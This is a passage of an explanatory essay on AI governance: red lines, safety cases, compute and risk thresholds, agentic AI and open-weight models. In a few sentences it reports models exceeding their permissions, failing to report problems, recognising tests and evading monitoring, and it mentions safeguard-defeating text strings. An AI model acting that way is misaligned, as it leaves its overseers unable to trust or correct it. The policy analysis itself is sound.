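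Governments have so far mostly prohibited particular uses of AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans public social scoring and subliminal manipulation. Among the authors' precedents, the closest to a limit on model behaviour that developers must prove they meet is a Chinese rule requiring providers of generative AI to demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. This censorship rule is an awkward precedent for a campaign that wants to protect liberty, because a government that can require such proof can also choose which opinions models must not express.

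### Two lines, one much easier to draw

Regulators can only enforce a red line if someone can test whether a system crosses it. The authors suggest starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

Self-replication is one of their easier cases. They define it as an AI system copying or improving itself without human approval. Testers could give a model access to its own files and a rented server, set it an unrelated task, and check whether a second copy starts running. Copying leaves evidence, but unapproved improvement is harder to identify. When AI writes most of the code for its successor and a manager has approved the project but not each change, it isn't obvious whether a human has approved the improvement. Regulators would do better to treat copying and improvement as separate red lines.

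Power-seeking is much harder to define. The authors ask whether it would include giving a persuasive answer or trying to get more computing power for a harmless task. They tentatively suggest banning any action that leaves the AI substantially better able to reach its goals later. But installing useful software or saving notes for tomorrow also makes an agent better able to reach its goals, so the ban's scope would depend on what "substantially" means. They also suggest a list of special cases, which would be easier to enforce but would miss any route to power that nobody had thought to include.

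A reader commenting on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, suspected that it would be hard to define clear, enforceable red lines without ruling out good uses such as self-driving cars. This is a real difficulty, because one of the campaign's proposed lines, against operating critical infrastructure without human oversight, could cover a driverless bus network, depending on the definition of infrastructure. The same reader thought a ban on self-replication might be workable.

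### The burden of proof

Once regulators have defined a line, developers would have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross it. If they couldn't, they would have to "go back to the drawing board". The proof would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The authors accept that fines and lawsuits can address some harms, but argue that penalties are no use once people have permanently lost control.

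They compare this to nuclear power. An operator has to show that the probability of failure is extremely low before starting a reactor, and regulators can set that requirement even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that meets it.

The main objection, which the authors raise themselves, is that developers of today's language models couldn't show that their models will stay within the red lines. "Probably they cannot", the authors write, and they give two reasons. Nobody can trace in enough detail why a model produces a given output. A better analysis would also probably show the model breaking the rules, because it learned by imitating people, who do many things that an AI shouldn't.

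Testing alone can't solve this. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million prompts, a tester would need to run about three million random prompts without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to prompts similar to those in the test, and attackers look for unusual ones. By 2026 the leading models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, so good behaviour in a test was weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

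The nuclear comparison is weakest here. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, and if two independent safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, both will fail at once about one time in a million. Nobody has such failure rates for the parts of a language model, and one clever prompt may defeat several safeguards at once. Nuclear regulators also accept a very small probability of disaster. If AI regulators did the same, a red line would in practice become a numerical risk threshold.

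The authors reply that the required level of safety should depend on what is needed to protect humanity, whether or not developers can provide it. People shouldn't have to accept a substantial risk of extinction because companies don't fully understand what they are building. This argument is convincing when the risk is extinction.

Requiring proof that a behaviour won't recur is too strict for impersonation. If a chatbot claimed to be human once in ten million conversations, it would cross one of the authors' red lines, and its developer would have to withdraw it unless they could rule out a repeat. Applied to the whole list of red lines, this standard would probably remove every major chatbot from the market. The authors come close to accepting this when they call for new kinds of AI that are safe by design, but they don't discuss the harm to people and businesses that depend on the current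 kind. It would make more sense to require such proof only for a few catastrophic behaviours, such as self-replication and help with biological weapons.

### The 2026 deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, during a session of the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories asked governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers include The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, and the Berkeley research centre that Russell directs. Over 200 people and 50 organisations had signed by the launch. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, later gave totals of more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including 15 winners of the Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

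Governments do not appear to have reached the agreement by early December 2026. A year earlier, experts had met behind closed doors at the Athens Roundtable, a conference series on AI and the rule of law, to look for diplomatic routes to "measurable and enforceable" red lines, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). In August 2026, The Future Society's page *International AI Governance* still described the organisation's task as building consensus and coalitions. Su Cizem, an analyst there, called international AI policy geopolitically very difficult in *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem*, an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety.

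The list of signatories was never a good guide to the campaign's chances of success, because former ministers can't commit their countries to anything. Governments could still issue a general declaration before the deadline, but that would be less than the campaign asked for. Its text calls for "clear and verifiable" red lines that hold all providers of advanced AI to shared thresholds.

### The March 2026 post on agents

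In March 2026, Sara Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues, including Rossi, wrote a post on AI agents, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. They concentrated on vocabulary, though the post would have been a natural place to return to loss of control, since an AI has to be able to act in order to copy itself or gather resources.

In their account, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy and uses tools to reach specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over a long period with little supervision. By these definitions, a program that books a train ticket is an agent, while a system that organises a conference, with one agent negotiating with hotels and another handling registrations, is agentic AI.

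The distinction is more useful for describing products than for judging danger. One agent with a company's bank password and a week without supervision could do more harm than a dozen agents that summarise news articles together. Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues suggest that later work could classify systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact, which would give a regulator much more information.

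Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues say little about risk. They note that developers see room for improvement in security, privacy and accuracy, and that adoption shouldn't be confused with maturity. Nearly half of respondents to a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, used agents or planned to, but the figure doesn't separate the two groups. The post doesn't mention agents that resist correction, exceed their permissions or pursue the wrong goal. This is partly because it draws on an OECD working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which compares definitions and describes uptake. Still, the post defines agentic AI by long operation, open-ended surroundings and minimal supervision, without discussing the danger that people would find it hardest to notice under these conditions that something had gone wrong.

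By the end of 2026, developers' own tests had caught leading models exceeding their permissions and failing to report problems to the people they worked for. None of this amounted to the catastrophe that Naudé and Barten described, because people noticed and could still intervene. But they relied on imperfect monitoring to notice, and some models were getting better at evading it. Governments were also adopting AI agents. The latest post on the subject on *The AI Wonk*, from 25 September 2026, is about agents that act on a government's behalf.

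## Posts on risk thresholds and open-weight models

A risk threshold sets in advance the point at which somebody has to act, whereas a red line forbids a use or behaviour outright. The required action can be as mild as more testing. In July 2024 the OECD Secretariat asked the public how to set thresholds for advanced AI in *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a post written on behalf of the three co-chairs of the Expert Group on AI Futures. The post takes its definition from NIST, the US standards agency, which describes thresholds as values that "trigger a response, action, or escalation".

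### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is set by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A capability threshold is set by what the finished model can do, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, and usually pairs each ability with the safeguards a developer must then have. A risk threshold in the strict sense limits the probability and severity of harm, for example to a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. The consultation post calls all three "risk thresholds", which invites confusion because a compute threshold doesn't measure risk.

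Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can work it out before training starts. The usual estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). That is below 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below the 10²⁶ threshold in the US executive order of 2023.

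By the same arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter model would cross 10²⁵ FLOP at about 24 trillion tokens, so its developer could stay below the threshold by stopping at 23 trillion and have almost the same model with fewer duties. Total size is also a poor guide to training compute, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A trillion-parameter model that uses 30 billion at a time would need 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, less than half as much as the 70-billion-parameter model.

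The EU rule that the post cites is still in force. President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025, and California's governor vetoed the state's draft bill, though a later state law, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶. The post's other examples were voluntary: company safety policies, commitments by 15 companies to the US government, and promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The post says that 27 countries committed in Seoul to setting thresholds. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a page about a later event, describes a weaker "ambition to identify" them.

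The post acknowledges that some people find compute thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", and the case against the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has since grown stronger. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had taken less compute than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). A commenter on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest Claude models may still exceed the threshold. McCandlish credited much recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

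The lower threshold only delays the point at which capable models escape it. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years and would fall below the EU's threshold as well.

### What the experts wanted

The OECD also ran an expert survey alongside the consultation. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both. Three of the paper's six authors worked at OECD.AI. Of the 379 experts invited to the survey, 268 were from the OECD's network and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

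Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). These concerns are related because a company that tests its own model has a reason to find it just below the threshold. Participants firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed those set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

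The table gives their average scores for each type of threshold and for what should happen when a system crosses it.

| Type | Should exist | Response to a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.28 | Assess the risks further (0.97) |
| Capability | 1.13 | Add safeguards (1.23); pause if adequate ones are impossible (0.83) |
| Red line | 1.01 | Pause development and deployment (1.27) |
| Risk | 1.07 | Examine the system further before deployment (1.49) |

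Compute thresholds got the weakest support and the widest spread of answers. Participants mostly accepted compute as a way to select systems for closer scrutiny (0.68), but company employees leaned against even that (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). Only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Self-interest may explain some of it, but people who train models also know how loosely compute tracks ability.

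Participants agreed that there should be a level above which a risk counts as unacceptable (an average of 1.25), but their average was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block deployment. Their main reason was that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. That is a fair reason to distrust an automatic rule, but if crossing the threshold has no consequences, a company can still deploy a system whose risk is "unacceptable".

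Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds are a good idea, so their survey cannot show that experts prefer them to, say, stricter liability. They admit that the questions may have made thresholds seem desirable. Some of the wording was also ambiguous. Participants strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), by which the survey team meant that regulators should update them often, but a participant could just as easily have taken it to mean that they should never need updating. Nearly half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain, which is a narrow base for an international standard.

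The public consultation drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted to combine it with other thresholds. Only three thought compute was enough by itself. One participant warned that a threshold set too high becomes "a decorative measure", which is close to what McCandlish later said about 10²⁶. Fourteen proposed thresholds based on where a system is deployed and how many people it reaches. These would catch cases the other measures miss, such as a modest model used to decide benefit claims for an entire country.

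### One in a billion

In February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held a session on risk thresholds. The speakers included a nuclear safety official, an aerospace engineer and staff from Google DeepMind and Meta. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD blog's account of the discussion, starts with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

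Participants doubted that anyone could set such a number for advanced AI. The systems are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, so nobody can list everything people will do with them.

Incident data is only part of the problem. Aircraft makers and nuclear plant builders calculate such figures from the failure rates of parts, which nobody has for language models. AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of the flight-hour. One catastrophe per billion prompts may sound as strict as the aviation rule, but at that rate a service that answers a billion prompts a day would cause one catastrophe a day on average.

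Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This counters the claim that a young industry must wait for decades of accidents before anyone sets a limit, but it is weaker support for the idea that AI developers could show they comply with one. Reactor engineers could draw on known physics and on other industries' experience with pumps and valves. A reactor design also stays in use for decades, while a leading AI model may have a successor within months.

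Many developers therefore use capability thresholds, which they can at least test. But participants also pointed out how hard it is to translate a capability into a risk. Suppose a study finds that a model doubles a would-be attacker's chance of making a biological weapon, from 0.1% to 0.2%. If 20 people a year seriously try, the yearly chance of at least one success rises from about 2% to about 4%. If only two people try, it rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. The size of the risk therefore depends on the number of attackers, which no test of the model can reveal.

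Numbers can also make it harder to see that "safe enough" is a value judgement. The participants wanted governments, companies, civil society and the public to keep discussing thresholds together.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A score of ten means that it is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a better measure than compute alone because it also reflects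 gains in efficiency.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure the week before and published OpenAI's scores. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity doesn't reflect this later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without outside checks, the plan would amount to thresholds set by AI companies alone, the idea that the OECD's experts had rejected most firmly.

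### How open is open?

Company employees and the other survey respondents also disagreed over whether models with publicly available weights need their own thresholds. Employees leaned against (−0.42) and the others in favour (0.52). Luis Aranda and Karine Perset of the OECD wrote about such open-weight models in August 2025, the month OpenAI released one called GPT-OSS. Their post, the OECD's *AI openness*, summarises the OECD's longer report, *AI Openness* (2025).

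Aranda and Perset treat openness as a spectrum. A developer can publish some parts of a model, such as its code, documentation, training data or weights, and withhold the rest. Some developers publish code but no weights, and others publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. The term "open source" comes from ordinary software and doesn't distinguish between these cases. The weights matter most for misuse because anyone who has them, the model's design and suitable hardware can run the model and train it further without the developer's permission.

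The OECD found that about 55% of commercially available foundation models were open-weight in April 2025. The figure comes from an experimental database of models that cloud companies offer over the internet. The database counts each model once, however many customers it has, and doesn't show shares of sales. The claim in the longer report's summary that open-weight models make up "over half of the market" is therefore too strong.

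Open-weight models can help competition because a start-up can adapt one instead of paying to train its own, and several cloud companies can offer the same model and compete on price. A hospital can also run a model on its own machines and keep patient records on site. All this could reduce the concentration of power that worried the Expert Group, although start-ups still need computing power and skilled staff.

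A later OECD paper, written for the G7 in 2026, gives figures for the benefits. Open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at launch, often at a much lower price, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. The paper also finds, across 33 countries, that those with more open-source AI activity tend to have faster economic growth. This is a correlation, and growth may encourage such activity as much as the activity encourages growth. The paper leaves the risks to future research.

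### Once the weights are out

A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for abuse, ban a customer or fix a fault for everyone at once. It loses these abilities when it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies. Users can also retrain the published model to remove its safeguards. Customers can retrain closed models too, but the developer can inspect the data they use.

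The evidence differs by type of misuse. The OECD cites research that links the release of image-generating models such as Stable Diffusion to a significant rise in child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who did not consent. It describes misuse in biology and chemistry as speculative and the evidence as inconclusive. Cyberattacks fall between these cases, since small open models can help criminals automate fraudulent emails, but defenders can use the same models to rehearse attacks. Open weights can also endanger closed models. Researchers have used them to devise strings of text that defeat a model's safeguards, and some of these strings also worked on closed systems.

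### Marginal risk

Aranda and Perset advise governments to ask about the marginal risk of open-weight models, rather than whether the models are good or bad. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what closed models and other tools, such as search engines, already make possible.

A hypothetical model writes fraudulent emails about as well as existing chatbots do. If criminals cheat 10,000 people a month without it and 10,100 with it, its release accounts for 100 victims a month. A second hypothetical model can break into hospital computers in ways no available tool can. If attackers shut down one hospital a month without it and ten with it, its release accounts for nine of the ten shutdowns. The first model's developer has a good case for publishing the weights, especially if many honest users would benefit. The second model's developer should probably keep the weights private or first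 share them only with people who can repair the hospitals' software.

The first case is less simple than the post suggests, because the added risk of an open-weight model should be measured against what criminals can actually get from closed models. Aranda and Perset write that this risk may be relatively small if closed commercial systems already offer the same abilities. But a closed service may refuse most criminal requests and ban the people who make them, while a copy of an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer will do neither once its safeguards are gone.

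The post raises a different objection, the "boiling frog" effect. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so tolerance for harm can gradually rise. If each of 20 releases adds 5% to the harm that existed before it, every one may look acceptable, but total harm ends up about 2.65 times as high (1.05²⁰). Aranda and Perset answer that governments and developers should use marginal assessments only within a broader risk-management strategy.

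That answer is sensible but doesn't identify what would stop the creep. The moving baseline is correct for one developer with one model, because withholding an ability that everyone already has protects nobody. But governments have to worry about total harm, so they could compare every new model with the tools of a fixed year, or cap the total. A cap would be a risk threshold, with the same measurement problems that came up in Paris.

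The baseline also depends on the least careful developer. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations criticises a release decision that rested on a "moving target" and had no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. This narrow gap makes the boiling-frog problem worse, because almost every open release can pass as something already available, even as the abilities anyone can download keep growing. Developers still have no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), another report from the Centre for Future Generations. It proposes tiers of access, with wider release only after a developer has shown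 that the model is safe enough.
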